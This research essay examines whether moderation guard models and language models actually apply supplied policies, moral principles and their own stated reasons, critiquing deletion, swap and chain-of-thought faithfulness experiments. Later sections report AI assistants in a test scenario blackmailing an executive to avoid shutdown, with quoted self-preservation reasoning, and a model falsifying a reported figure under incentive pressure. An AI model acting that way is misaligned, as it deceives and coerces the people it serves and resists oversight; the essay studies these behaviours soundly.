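On a version of the benchmark DynaBench in which the researchers had shuffled the rules and deleted some of them, DynaGuard-8B got 71.8% of verdicts right, compared with 63.1% for Qwen3-4B, or 65.0% with reasoning. A platform that chose by accuracy would have picked DynaGuard-8B, the model that responded least when the violated rule was removed.

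*LPG* concludes that fine-tuning weakened DynaGuard-8B's ability to reason about policies. That may be true, but the study didn't run the test on DynaGuard-8B's base model, so other differences between the models could explain the result. Qwen3-4B's 64% may also rest on few cases, because a verdict can flip to "safe" only if it started as "unsafe", and the model's scores imply that it correctly flagged a violation in only about 7% of all cases.

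Some verdicts may also flip for reasons unrelated to the deleted rule. On another benchmark, shuffling the rules lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, although the correct verdicts did not depend on the order of the rules. Deleting a rule also moves the ones after it, so a careful test needs a control that only reorders the list.

### A guard that cites the right clause

*LPG* also introduces its own guard, called LPG. It compresses its reasoning into ten internal steps that never become text, then outputs a verdict and the number of any rule it flags as violated. Almost every training example had a new list of rules, so that the guard could not rely on a rule's position or memorised wording.

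In August, Sadhu and colleagues tested whether LPG had learned to apply the rules. They gave it 200 violations, each with the violated rule and four irrelevant ones, and it flagged 182 as unsafe. They then changed the list of rules in several ways.

| Change to the list | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all the rules | 44.5% |
| Remove only the violated rule | 44.5% |
| Replace the violated rule with a counterpart that permits the case | 7.1% |
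| Reorder the rules | 7.5% |
| Add more irrelevant rules | 2.7% |

LPG gave the correct position of the violated rule in the list 91% to 95% of the time. But replacing that rule with one that permitted the case changed no more verdicts than reordering the list did, so there is hardly any sign that the rule's content affected the verdicts.

A model that follows rules should change more verdicts when a rule is replaced with a permissive one than when it is deleted, but the gap between 44.5% and 7.1% is in the opposite direction. LPG seems to have responded to whether the list contained a rule on the same subject, and much less to what that rule allowed. A moderation model with this fault could remove the post with the home address and cite a clause that permits home addresses. A deletion test alone would have missed the fault and suggested that the clause had a moderate influence.

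LPG's task was hard because the replacement was subtle. The two versions of each rule contained the same limits and differed only in which limit applied to which category. To detect the change, the guard had to identify the category in the case, find its limit and compare two numbers. A more obvious replacement, such as "Users may post private residential addresses", might have flipped more verdicts. Citing the correct clause was much easier, because the other four rules came from different fields.

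### Changing the rule in 20 domains

In October, the same research group published a broader test, *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026). They took about 200 cases from each of 20 domains, including data protection, finance and the content policies of Reddit and X. About half of the cases were violations. The prompt contained a rule, a scenario and an instruction to answer in one word, "compliant" or "non-compliant". The researchers then deleted the rule, swapped it for a typical rule from another domain, or negated it by changing "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not".

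| Model | Flips, rule deleted | Flips, rule swapped | Flips, rule negated | Flips, all changes | Flips expected under the null model | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 9.4% | 48.3% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 7.0% | 50.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 48.6% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
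| Mistral-7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.9% | 50.2% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

Averaged over models and domains, about 7% of verdicts flipped. The null model is the flip rate to expect if the verdict after a change were unrelated to the verdict before it:

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

If a guard answers "compliant" half the time with both the original and the altered rule, unrelated verdicts would differ half the time. Llama Guard 3 answered "compliant" in 98.5% of cases with the original rules and 99.6% with the altered ones, so even unrelated verdicts would differ only 1.9% of the time. The researchers had also put each rule into a slot meant for the guard's own safety categories, and its accuracy was close to chance. We can therefore learn little from its results about guards built for supplied policies.

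Every model changed its verdict less often than its null model predicts, but this is weak evidence that the models ignore the rules. Any model that uses the scenario will tend to give the same verdict twice, whether or not it also uses the rule.

A more useful comparison is with a model that follows the supplied rule perfectly. A case about hospital records doesn't break a rule about cryptocurrency, so after a swap such a model should nearly always answer "compliant". It would change its verdict on most of the original violations, or close to half of all cases. The general-purpose models changed theirs in 7.9% to 11.8% of cases. The comparison is rough because some domains overlap, and someone who breaks European data protection law may well break California's too.

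The prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, about 50 words, which probably lowered the flip rates. If the part that decided a case came later, the model never received it, so deleting the rule removed nothing relevant. The low rates therefore apply to shortened rules, and complete rules might have had more influence.

A second prompt supplied the full rule and told the model to copy out the most relevant clause before giving its verdict. This did not significantly improve any model's accuracy, and it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 2.8 points on cases where the verdict had seemed insensitive to the rule. The researchers didn't repeat the deletions and swaps with this prompt, so the clause may still have influenced the verdicts more than it did under the first prompt.

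### Cases that need no rule

The main reply to these findings is that most of the cases are easy. A model doesn't need the text of a privacy law to recognise that a clinic was wrong to send patient records to a stranger. If the model's default verdict is already correct, deleting the rule should change little, as with the privacy clause that added only 0.05 to the probability of removing a home address.

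The accuracy figures support this reply. Deleting the rule lowered accuracy by 3.4 points for Llama-3.3-70B and half a point for Llama-3.1-8B, while the other two general-purpose models became slightly more accurate. In their August paper, Sadhu and colleagues had found that even a classifier based on word counts could distinguish violations from compliant cases in the same collection, scoring 0.90 with the rule and 0.93 without it, where 0.5 is guessing. The scenarios reveal most of the answers, even after the researchers removed the field that stated the outcome.

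To test whether models use a rule when they need it, Sadhu and colleagues selected the cases in which a model was right with the rule and wrong without it. If models do use the rule in these cases, swapping it for another should flip many of the verdicts. The swap flipped between 73% and 100% of them.

| Model | Selected cases | Flips, rule swapped | Flips expected under the null model |
|---|---|---|---|
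| Llama-3.1-8B | 132 | 78.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 120 | 75.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94 | 74.5% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 187 | 73.3% | 72.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 49 | 100% | 100% |

They read this as evidence that models track the rule closely when it decides the case. But the selection makes a high flip rate likely, because every selected verdict had already flipped when the rule was removed, and a swap also removes that rule.

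The null model also shows how little the 73–100% flip rates mean. Null rates are high in this subset because the verdicts lean strongly one way before the swap and the other way after it. If nearly all the selected cases start as "non-compliant" and most become "compliant", randomly reassigning the new verdicts among the cases would still produce many flips. Only Llama-3.1-8B clearly exceeded its null rate, and Mistral-7B just missed the threshold. Llama Guard 3 had the 100% flip rate, but its null rate is also 100%. When the researchers negated the rules, no model flipped significantly more often than its null rate.

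Only six cases met the selection criterion for all four general-purpose models. If the criterion had picked out cases that require the rule, the models should have agreed on more of them. Qwen2.5-7B's results also suggest that many of the flipped verdicts were borderline. Deleting the rule made 94 of its correct verdicts wrong, but its overall accuracy rose, so the deletion must have corrected more than 94 others.

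The easy-cases reply therefore explains the low flip rates well, but this subset doesn't show that the models apply rules when they need them. Results on ContractNLI are more encouraging. Its "rule" is a statement to check against an extract from a contract, so a model without it has no question to answer. Changing the statement flipped 31.8% of Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts, and the model's accuracy with the original statements was 78.6%. The flip rate was also high, at 25.5%, on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, but the model's accuracy there was no better than chance.

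### Why removing the whole policy had opposite effects

Removing every rule lowered accuracy by 12 to 20 points in the *LPG* study, but deleting the rule lowered the general-purpose models' accuracy by at most 3.4 points in the October study. The difference probably comes from the verdict models give when they have no rule. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafePyramid* that DynaBench contains rules such as "Never use emojis" and a requirement to thank the customer at the end. As with the ban on photographs of lunch, models don't apply such rules by default, so without a policy the models in the *LPG* study fell back on "safe" and missed nearly all the violations. Most violations in the October study were recognisably wrong without a rule.

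Removing the policy can appear to help. When Sadhu and colleagues ran the LPG guard on DynaBench, it separated violations from other cases with a score of 0.681 under the correct policy, 0.687 under an unrelated one and 0.913 with none. They found that many of the labels can be predicted from word choice in the test conversations. A long policy also pushes part of the conversation out of the 1,024 tokens that LPG can read, so removing it leaves room for more of the conversation. The higher score therefore doesn't show that policies confuse the guard.

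This result is consistent with the collapse to "safe", because the separation score depends only on how the guard ranks the cases. A guard can print "safe" for every case and still assign a higher probability of "unsafe" to violations than it assigns to harmless cases.

### Two rules crossed with two scenarios

A better test needs cases that a model can't answer from the scenario alone. Sadhu and colleagues first paired each of 208 scenarios with two rules, one permissive and one prohibitive. But a model could get every case right without reading the scenario, just by noticing whether the rule sounded permissive.

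A crossed design solved this problem by combining two rules with two scenarios. In one set, the rules state when a bank may use simplified checks on a dormant account. The bank uses these checks on accounts that hold $2,500.

| Rule | Personal account with $2,500 | Institutional account with $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of $1,000 for personal accounts and $5,000 for institutional ones | Violation | Compliant |
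| Limit of $5,000 for personal accounts and $1,000 for institutional ones | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule is paired with one scenario that violates it and one that complies, and each scenario with one rule it violates and one it satisfies, so neither text alone predicts the answer. A word-count classifier scores exactly 0.5 even with both texts, because it adds up evidence from separate words and can't represent how a rule and a scenario fit together. The correct labels come from comparing the numbers, so they don't depend on anyone's judgement. There are 200 sets of four, or 800 rows, across eight regulatory domains.

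A moderation version of this test could use one policy that forbids home addresses but allows work addresses, and another that does the reverse. A model that always removes home addresses and keeps work addresses would handle both correctly under the first policy and incorrectly under the second. It would get a perfect score on an ordinary test set that included only the first policy.

Sadhu and colleagues count a set as correct only if all four verdicts are right. Random guessing would get one set in 16 right, or 6.25%. A model that ignores the rule scores 0%, because it gives a scenario the same verdict under both rules and one of those verdicts must be wrong. Scores near zero are therefore expected from a model that uses only half of the problem.

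| Model | Separation of violations from compliant cases | Sets with all four verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| LPG | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one-token answer | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard never receive the rule, so they could not have passed. LPG receives it but got only 1% of the sets right. The two Llama rows give the most informative comparison because they use the same model, rules and scenarios. The model got no sets right when it had to answer with a single token, but got about three-quarters right when it could reason first.

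The problem has several steps, which may explain the difference. A model has to identify the account type, look up its limit and compare that limit with the balance. Written reasoning lets the model use the result of one step in the next. The simple classifier in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* could often predict a refusal before the reasoning began, but on this problem the reasoning must have changed many verdicts.

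The reasoning result comes from only 40 of the 200 sets, with one prompt and one random seed. The 74.4% (95% confidence interval 58.9% to 85.4%) corresponds to 29 of 39 sets, so one set seems to have dropped out. Because reasoning also used more computation, Sadhu and colleagues claim only that the test is solvable, not that written reasoning is necessary. One-token answers may not fail on simpler rules, such as a ban on all home addresses, which requires no comparison of numbers. A platform should test its moderation model in the mode it uses in practice, because one-token answers may reveal little about how the model applies rules when it reasons.

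### Policies that contradict the default

A platform can also look for cases where its policy and the model's default disagree. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, first asked two small models to label content "remove" or "allow" without a policy. They then supplied either a more permissive policy, to see whether "remove" labels changed to "allow", or a stricter one, to see whether "allow" labels changed to "remove".

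| Content | Model | Removals that became "allow" under the permissive policy | Allowed items that became "remove" under the strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical claims | Llama-3.1-8B | 69.4% | 10.2% |
| Medical claims | Mistral-7B | 80.0% | 67.4% |
| Hate speech | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.9% | 48.0% |
| Hate speech | Mistral-7B | 73.4% | 58.1% |

The supplied policy clearly influenced these verdicts, and much more than one would expect from the 7% average in the October study. Barreto and colleagues emphasise the verdicts that didn't change, which they attribute to the model's earlier training counteracting the operator's policy.

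The figures probably overstate this resistance. For each model and type of content, the cases that count as conflicts with one policy or the other add up to 100% of the sample, so every item the model allowed by default counts as a conflict with the strict policy, including items that the strict policy also allows. The strict medical policy permits claims with mainstream scientific support, so a model that keeps allowing such a claim has followed the policy. The 10.2% for Llama-3.1-8B may therefore include many correct decisions. A measure of resistance would have to count only the cases in which the new policy requires a different verdict.

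The same issue affects Barreto and colleagues' results after fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B changed only 5.1% of its "allow" verdicts on posts that human annotators had labelled neither hateful nor offensive. They count the rest as failures, although a policy against offensive content gives no reason to remove those posts.

### Frontier models

Most of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so their results may not carry over to much larger ones. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* includes a frontier-scale model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Models in the study judged whether the recorded actions of AI agents broke a safety policy. The study compared two kinds of change to that policy. One replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, for example by prohibiting only "clear and significant violations" instead of "any violation". The other reworded the policy,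 and three human annotators had to confirm that its meaning had not changed.

| Model | Flips, strict policy made lenient | Flips, policy reworded, beyond normal variation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | −0.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% |

Normal variation is how often a model's verdict changes when it gets an identical prompt. GPT-5.6-sol changed its verdicts slightly less often than that when the wording changed, but it changed 59% of them when the policy became lenient. All of those changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", as expected of a model that responds to the policy's meaning.

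These figures hardly support the paper's conclusion that its four main judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. Even for Gemini-3-Flash, which had the smallest ratio, leniency had more than four times the effect of rewording. The paper also classes GPT-5.6-sol as "Fragile", mainly because 31% of its flips (not of all its verdicts) occurred when rewording changed the verdict on a clear case. Many of those flips may be random variation, since rewording caused no more flips than rerunning the same prompt.

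The 59% can't be read as a flip rate for ordinary cases, because half of the items in the study's sample were ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the original benchmark. Verdicts on ambiguous items are more likely to depend on how strict the policy is. Switching to a lenient policy also always favours "safe", so a model could respond correctly by following the policy's general tone without applying any particular clause. The crossed design removes this shortcut. GPT-5.6-sol's result is good evidence that the policy as a whole affected its verdicts, but it doesn't show that the model would respond correctly if only the privacy clause changed.

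Results on SafePyramid suggest that citing the right clauses is still hard for large models. Zhang and colleagues gave models a conversation and a policy averaging 16 to 33 rules, depending on the difficulty level, and asked for every rule the conversation violated. GPT-5.5 named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. Its score fell to 35.3% when the policy included exceptions and conditional rules, and to 12.9% when it used invented concepts. The standard is demanding because each conversation violated about six rules and one mistake made the whole answer wrong.

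The benchmark measures the accuracy of citations, not their influence, but wrong citations can also distort a deletion test. If the moderation model removes a post because of the harassment clause but mistakenly cites the privacy clause, deleting the privacy clause would leave the verdict unchanged. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model ignores the policy. Deleting each clause in turn would distinguish a model that ignores the policy from one that cites the wrong clause, but it would require more runs.

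### Moral principles in the prompt

*MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with moral principles. It tested ten open models on 400 medical dilemmas, either with one of three constitutions (ethical guidance in the prompt) or with none. The constitutions drew on the American Medical Association's (AMA) principles, guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO) and a short "first, do no harm" prompt.

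Other models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on four principles of medical ethics. Autonomy is respect for patients' own choices, non-maleficence is avoiding harm, beneficence is promoting people's welfare, and justice is fair treatment. The table gives averages over the ten models, calculated from the published scores.

| Constitution | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
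| None | 1.64 | 1.77 | 1.89 | 1.36 |
| AMA | 1.73 | 1.79 | 1.93 | 1.42 |
| WHO | 1.73 | 1.77 | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| "First, do no harm" | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.88 | 1.33 |

The scores for autonomy and justice changed the most, and the score for beneficence hardly changed. Autonomy and justice both rose under the WHO guidance, which stresses patient autonomy and fair access to care. This suggests that the content of the guidance had some effect. The "do no harm" prompt raised the score for avoiding harm by only about 0.02 and lowered the autonomy score by 0.06.

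Without any constitution, models averaged 1.89 out of 2 on beneficence, so guidance about helping patients had little room to raise the score. The stable score therefore doesn't mean that models ignore such guidance. Helping patients is another strong default, like the moderation model's tendency to remove home addresses. Instructing a model to give less weight to a patient's welfare would test whether beneficence responds to the prompt, because the instruction would push against that default.

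These scores measure what an answer discusses, which may differ from what it recommends. One justice criterion is whether the answer considers fair distribution of resources. A model that has just read guidance about fair access could add a paragraph about it and still recommend the same treatment. To test whether justice affected the recommendation, a researcher would need to remove only the passages about justice and check whether the recommendation changed. Yang and colleagues compared whole constitutions, so their results can't separate the effect of one principle from that of the rest of the text.

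A constitution can also affect answers in ways that have little to do with its principles. With the WHO guidance, Llama-3-8B's average score across the four principles fell from 1.57 to 1.25 on the dilemmas, although it rose slightly on a separate set of medical ethics questions. Its justice score on the dilemmas fell from 1.30 to 1.04, even though the guidance calls for fair access to care.

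## Does a moral reason in the model's own words drive its verdict

A researcher can delete a supplied clause from the prompt, but can't do this with a reason in the model's own words, because that reason is part of the output. Suppose the moderation model receives the post with the home address and no policy, and writes, "Publishing where she lives puts her at risk, so the post should come down." The prompt contains no principle about risk to delete. The model may be paraphrasing something it learned in training, and it might express the same principle in different words on the next run. If it wrote the sentence after answering "remove", the sentence had no effect on the verdict.

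In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) draw a causal graph of how a model produces its answer and its explanation. Both depend on the question, the model's weights, the prompt and the randomness of sampling, but not necessarily in the same way. A post-hoc explanation can therefore be faithful, because it can correctly describe what led to the answer, but only a reason that comes before the answer can be one of its causes.

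McMillan and colleagues tested explanations by changing concepts in the questions and checking whether the explanations emphasised the concepts that had most affected the answers. On questions about social stereotypes, explanations given after the answer scored lower than step-by-step reasoning for all three models. GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 0.613 to 0.419, where 1 is perfect. But they used only 20 questions, and the 90% intervals for those two scores overlap widely (0.32 to 0.91 and 0.12 to 0.71). On medical exam questions, the smallest model did better when it explained itself afterwards. The study is therefore only weak evidence that it matters whether a model explains itself before or after answering.

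### Moral reasoning before and after the choice

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 trolley problems in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups. The models either reasoned and then chose, or chose and then explained. Another model labelled the reasoning and explanations with 16 kinds of rationale, half of them consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and half deontological (based on duties or rules), such as treating everyone equally.

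| Order | Share of consequentialist rationales minus share of deontological ones | How often models saved the larger group (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, then choice | 0.052 | 0.792 |
| Choice, then explanation | 0.230 | 0.641 |

Samway and colleagues conclude that reasoning before the choice favours duties and later explanations favour consequences. Their averages support only a weaker claim, that duty-based rationales are more common before the choice than after it. Even before the choice, consequentialist rationales were slightly more common overall, mostly because of dilemmas about age. Duty-based rationales were more common in dilemmas about gender and social status.

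Surprisingly, models that reasoned first appealed less to consequences but saved the larger group more often. This may be because the two labels are too coarse. Samway and colleagues class "all lives have equal value" as deontological, yet it is a good reason to save five people over one. Models that used it more also tended to save the larger group more often.

This study varied whether the model wrote its rationales before or after choosing, but didn't intervene on any individual reason. Choices changed when the rationales came first, so the order had an effect, but that effect could come from any of the rationales or from the extra computation. Rationales also predicted choices better when they came first. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that those rationales are more faithful, but acknowledge that they can't establish causality.

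*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is an observational study of more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic moral dilemmas. The researchers sorted the responses by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% among people. Some models gave high-stage justifications for actions more typical of a lower stage, which Kasat and colleagues call moral decoupling. Across all the models, though, justifications and actions were strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1).

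I would not put much weight on the decoupling result.

Kohlberg's stages classify how someone justifies a choice, and either choice can be justified at any stage. Even a real contradiction between a model's stated reason and its action wouldn't show that the reason had no effect, since it may have made the action less likely without preventing it. The uniformity of the responses is more informative, as the average stage differed by only 0.33 between the dilemmas. If a model appeals to human dignity in every case, that appeal can't explain why it removes one post and keeps another.

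In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), three models wrote four reasoning steps on each of about 1,200 scenarios, and a scoring model divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks at every step. The leading framework changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, and 16% to 18% of the responses kept the same one throughout. Some of these changes may be noise, because the leading framework most commonly received only about 35 points, so a small difference in scoring could replace it. Still, a removal notice that cites only one principle from such reasoning leaves out others that may have mattered.

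Huang and colleagues instructed models to use a single framework, which lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4% when the models reasoned in steps. They also altered two models' internal activity during writing, which strengthened the link between consistent reasoning and accuracy in one model and erased it in the other. Neither intervention removed a stated reason, so neither shows whether a particular appeal to duty or welfare affected the verdict that followed it.

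*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) added cues meant to favour one group to the input for triage decisions. Sometimes the choices moved against the cue, and the reasoning then typically objected to discrimination or bias. The shift in choices is causal evidence about the cue, but the objection may have produced the shift or only accompanied it. The study sensibly uses the reasoning as a diagnostic rather than as its main evidence. Interventions are still needed when looking inside the model. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) similarly distinguishes how common ethics-related activity is in a model from how much it contributes to the output.

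### Quoting the policy after the decision

Policy citations in content moderation raise the same problem. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* asked models to justify their decisions on 1,000 posts that the social network Bluesky had already labelled, and to quote the supporting policy text. It then counted how often each model cited each of the policy's 177 rules.

When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 gave a post the same label, their rankings of the rules by citation frequency had a correlation of 0.82. When they gave different labels, the correlation fell to 0.58. Gemma never cited 50.3% of the rules, Qwen never cited 47.5%, and neither model cited 40.1%.

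The correlations don't show that the rules caused the decisions, because the labels could have produced the citations. A model that has just labelled a post "porn" will naturally quote the definition of porn, whatever led it to that label. Models will then quote similar rules when their labels match and different rules when they don't. The researchers found this pattern in disagreements over adult content, where each model tended to cite the rule for its own label.

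The uncited rules may also have had an effect. An exception that leads a model to keep a post might never appear in a justification for removing one. In the same study, adding the policy's detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged, so the rules mattered as a group. Finding out whether a cited rule mattered more than an uncited one would require removing rules individually, which the citation analysis didn't do.

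### Rules and judgements from a separate conversation

A platform could also ask a model for its principles in advance and check whether it acts on them. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) did this for four models and 45 categories of harmful request. Each model described its policy for a category, including any exceptions, and then received test requests in new conversations that didn't mention the policy. The audit collected 47,496 observations.

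| Model | Consistency with its stated rules (1 is perfect) | Categories with no testable rule |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.800 | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.545 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.294 | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.245 | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it would always refuse requests for religious proselytizing, then wrote a post promoting Hinduism when asked. This is good evidence that its stated rule misdescribed its behaviour. Mittal acknowledges that the questions may have encouraged the models to state stricter rules than they would have volunteered.

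A high score is less informative. All the violations came from a benchmark of clearly harmful requests, where the audit's scoring requires a refusal whether the stated rule is absolute or has exceptions. A model that refused all of them would score perfectly on that benchmark with almost any rule. The audit only compares a declared policy with behaviour, so it can't show that the policy guided the behaviour.

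*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared moral judgements with actions on individual cases. In one of its 248 scenarios, a hospital will receive a bonus if its average emergency-room wait is under 30 minutes, and an administrator has to report a wait of 38 minutes. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that the administrator should report the true figure. When the prompt put the model in the administrator's place, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

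OLMo-3 acted against its own judgement in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening. The two tasks differed in format as well as perspective, since the model could reason before judging but had to act by giving a single letter. However, the gap was smaller in matched scenarios without the pressure, so the format doesn't explain all of it. A moral judgement that looks sincere in one conversation doesn't guarantee what the same model will do in another.

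### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the reasoning

Researchers have to change a model's reasoning to find out whether it affects the answer that follows. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) established the standard ways of doing this: cutting the reasoning short, adding a mistake, replacing it with dots and paraphrasing it.

The experiments used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks, none of them about moral decisions. On algebra problems, the model's answer after its full reasoning differed from its answer without reasoning more than 60% of the time. On three sets of science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, so the extra computation alone couldn't explain the benefit of reasoning.

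Lanham and colleagues use each test to rule out one kind of failure, not to prove faithfulness. If cutting the reasoning short never changes the verdict "remove", the model probably didn't need the missing part. If the verdict does change, the missing part mattered, but it may have contained several reasons, or just the words "so the post should come down".

Researchers still corrupt single reasoning steps. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts steps in bracket matching, logic and arithmetic problems, using only cases with correct final answers. Moral reasoning is harder to corrupt in a controlled way. Changing 24% to 20% in an algebra problem creates a definite mistake, but changing "this puts her at risk" to "this informs her neighbours" replaces one consideration with another. A dilemma may also have no correct answer, so researchers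 can't always select cases by whether the model got the answer right.

*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, replaced models' entire chains of thought with arguments written by experts in moral philosophy. The experts wrote an argument of about 500 words for each of the two possible actions in 30 dilemmas. An argument against the model's original choice changed that choice 80.7% of the time for GPT-oss-120b and 92.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Arguments that supported the original choice changed it only 2.0% and 9.6% of the time, so replacing the model's text with an expert's had little effect by itself.

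*MoReBench* concludes that chains of thought are probably faithful in this setting, but its result supports only the narrower claim that text in the reasoning slot can determine a moral choice. The result doesn't show that the model's own reasoning determined its original choice, since a model might follow any 500-word argument placed there. The experiment also can't identify which reason was responsible, because the whole argument changed at once.

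In a more carefully controlled comparison, Reblitz-Richardson found that reasoning about the stakes before acting led to fewer violations by OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than a non-moral task of matched length. This rules out length as the explanation and is close to a sufficiency test for moral deliberation as a whole. But the deliberation seems to have strengthened the influence of the written rule more than concern for the people affected. In scenarios where following an approval rule would harm someone absent, deliberation still moved OLMo-3 towards the rule, while its effect on Llama-3.1 shrank to about a seventh of its usual size.

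### Deleting a sentence and letting the model continue

A model can restore a deleted reason in different words. If a researcher removes "this puts her at risk" from a moderation model's reasoning and lets the model continue, the model may write "strangers could now turn up at her door" two sentences later. The verdict will then stay the same even if the reason was essential.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, designed a method for this problem. They return to the point just before a sentence and have the model write many new continuations. For a sentence $S_i$, they measure

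$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\right]$$

Here $p(A)$ is the distribution of outcomes with the sentence in place, and $T_i$ is the new sentence that replaces it. The formula uses only runs in which $T_i$ differs in meaning from $S_i$. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the outcomes shift and is zero if they don't. A stricter version also requires that no later sentence restate the deleted content. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds of resampling needed to keep its content out.

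The method was applied to four models in a fictional office, where an AI assistant discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. For each model, 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail were selected, and 100 continuations were generated for each sentence. Some sentences gave self-preservation as a reason, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." These sentences disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing their content shifted the outcomes by only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects.

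The sentence about self-preservation had almost no measurable influence, though most readers would see it as an obvious motive. Macar and colleagues suggest that it was closer to a rationalisation, but they call this a null finding and not proof that self-preservation played no role. The planned shutdown was still in the prompt and could have influenced the model without appearing in the reasoning. Deleting a privacy clause has the same problem when the model already removes addresses by default. The contrast with the planning sentences is also weaker than it seems, because a sentence that commits to blackmail comes close to stating the decision.

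A résumé experiment by Macar and colleagues shows that a reason can regularly accompany a verdict without having much effect on it. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates, and the researchers measured how much each kind of sentence changed the chance of a "yes". Sentences calling a candidate overqualified had a strong effect. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanied a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. Similarly, a closing sentence about privacy could appear in nearly every removal without contributing to any of them.

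An unstated influence can also spread through the reasoning. Macar and colleagues took 40 exam questions where a hint made a wrong answer more likely, and selected chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied longer and longer portions of these chains into prompts without the hint. The wrong answer usually became gradually more common as the portion grew, with no single sentence responsible. If a threat in the post influenced the moderation model's reasoning in this way, deleting one sentence about privacy would reveal little about the threat's effect.

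#### Edits by another author

Text that someone else writes into a model's chain of thought can be out of distribution, even if it is good English. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical considerations or other reasons to hesitate into reasoning about blackmail and whistleblowing. The sentences came from people, other models or the same model in a different context, and those from each source had effects near zero on average.

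They then had the model generate candidate sentences at the exact point of the edit and chose those with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing entirely. The models often ignored or quickly overrode the handwritten sentences. A test that uses only handwritten edits could therefore make a reason appear to have no influence when the model has merely disregarded an awkward insertion.

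This seems to conflict with *MoReBench*, where text by human experts usually reversed the choice. The results may differ because the experts' text was the only reasoning the model had in *MoReBench*. When a single sentence from another source is inserted, the model still has its own reasoning around that sentence and can generate counterarguments afterwards.

#### Keeping the reason out

Preventing a reason from returning creates a selection problem. Suppose the moderation model answers "remove" in 95 of 100 continuations with the privacy reason in place. After the researcher deletes the reason, 60 of 100 new continuations restate it. All 60 of those end in "remove", but only 20 of the other 40 do.

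The removal rate after deletion is 80%, so comprehensiveness is 0.15. If the researcher discards the 60 continuations that restate the reason, the rate is 50% and comprehensiveness is 0.45. The larger figure is closer to the reason's full effect but may exaggerate it. In some of the remaining 40 continuations, the model might have identified the address as a shop's, which would leave it no cause to mention privacy or remove the post. Resampling only the sentence in which the reason returns, and keeping the text before it, discards less and so reduces this problem, but doesn't eliminate it.

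The researcher also has to decide what counts as restating a reason. Macar and colleagues treat a new sentence as different if its similarity to the original is below the median. That threshold is relative, so a weaker statement of the same principle could be counted as different. When the reason is a moral one, people should check a sample of sentences from both sides of the threshold.

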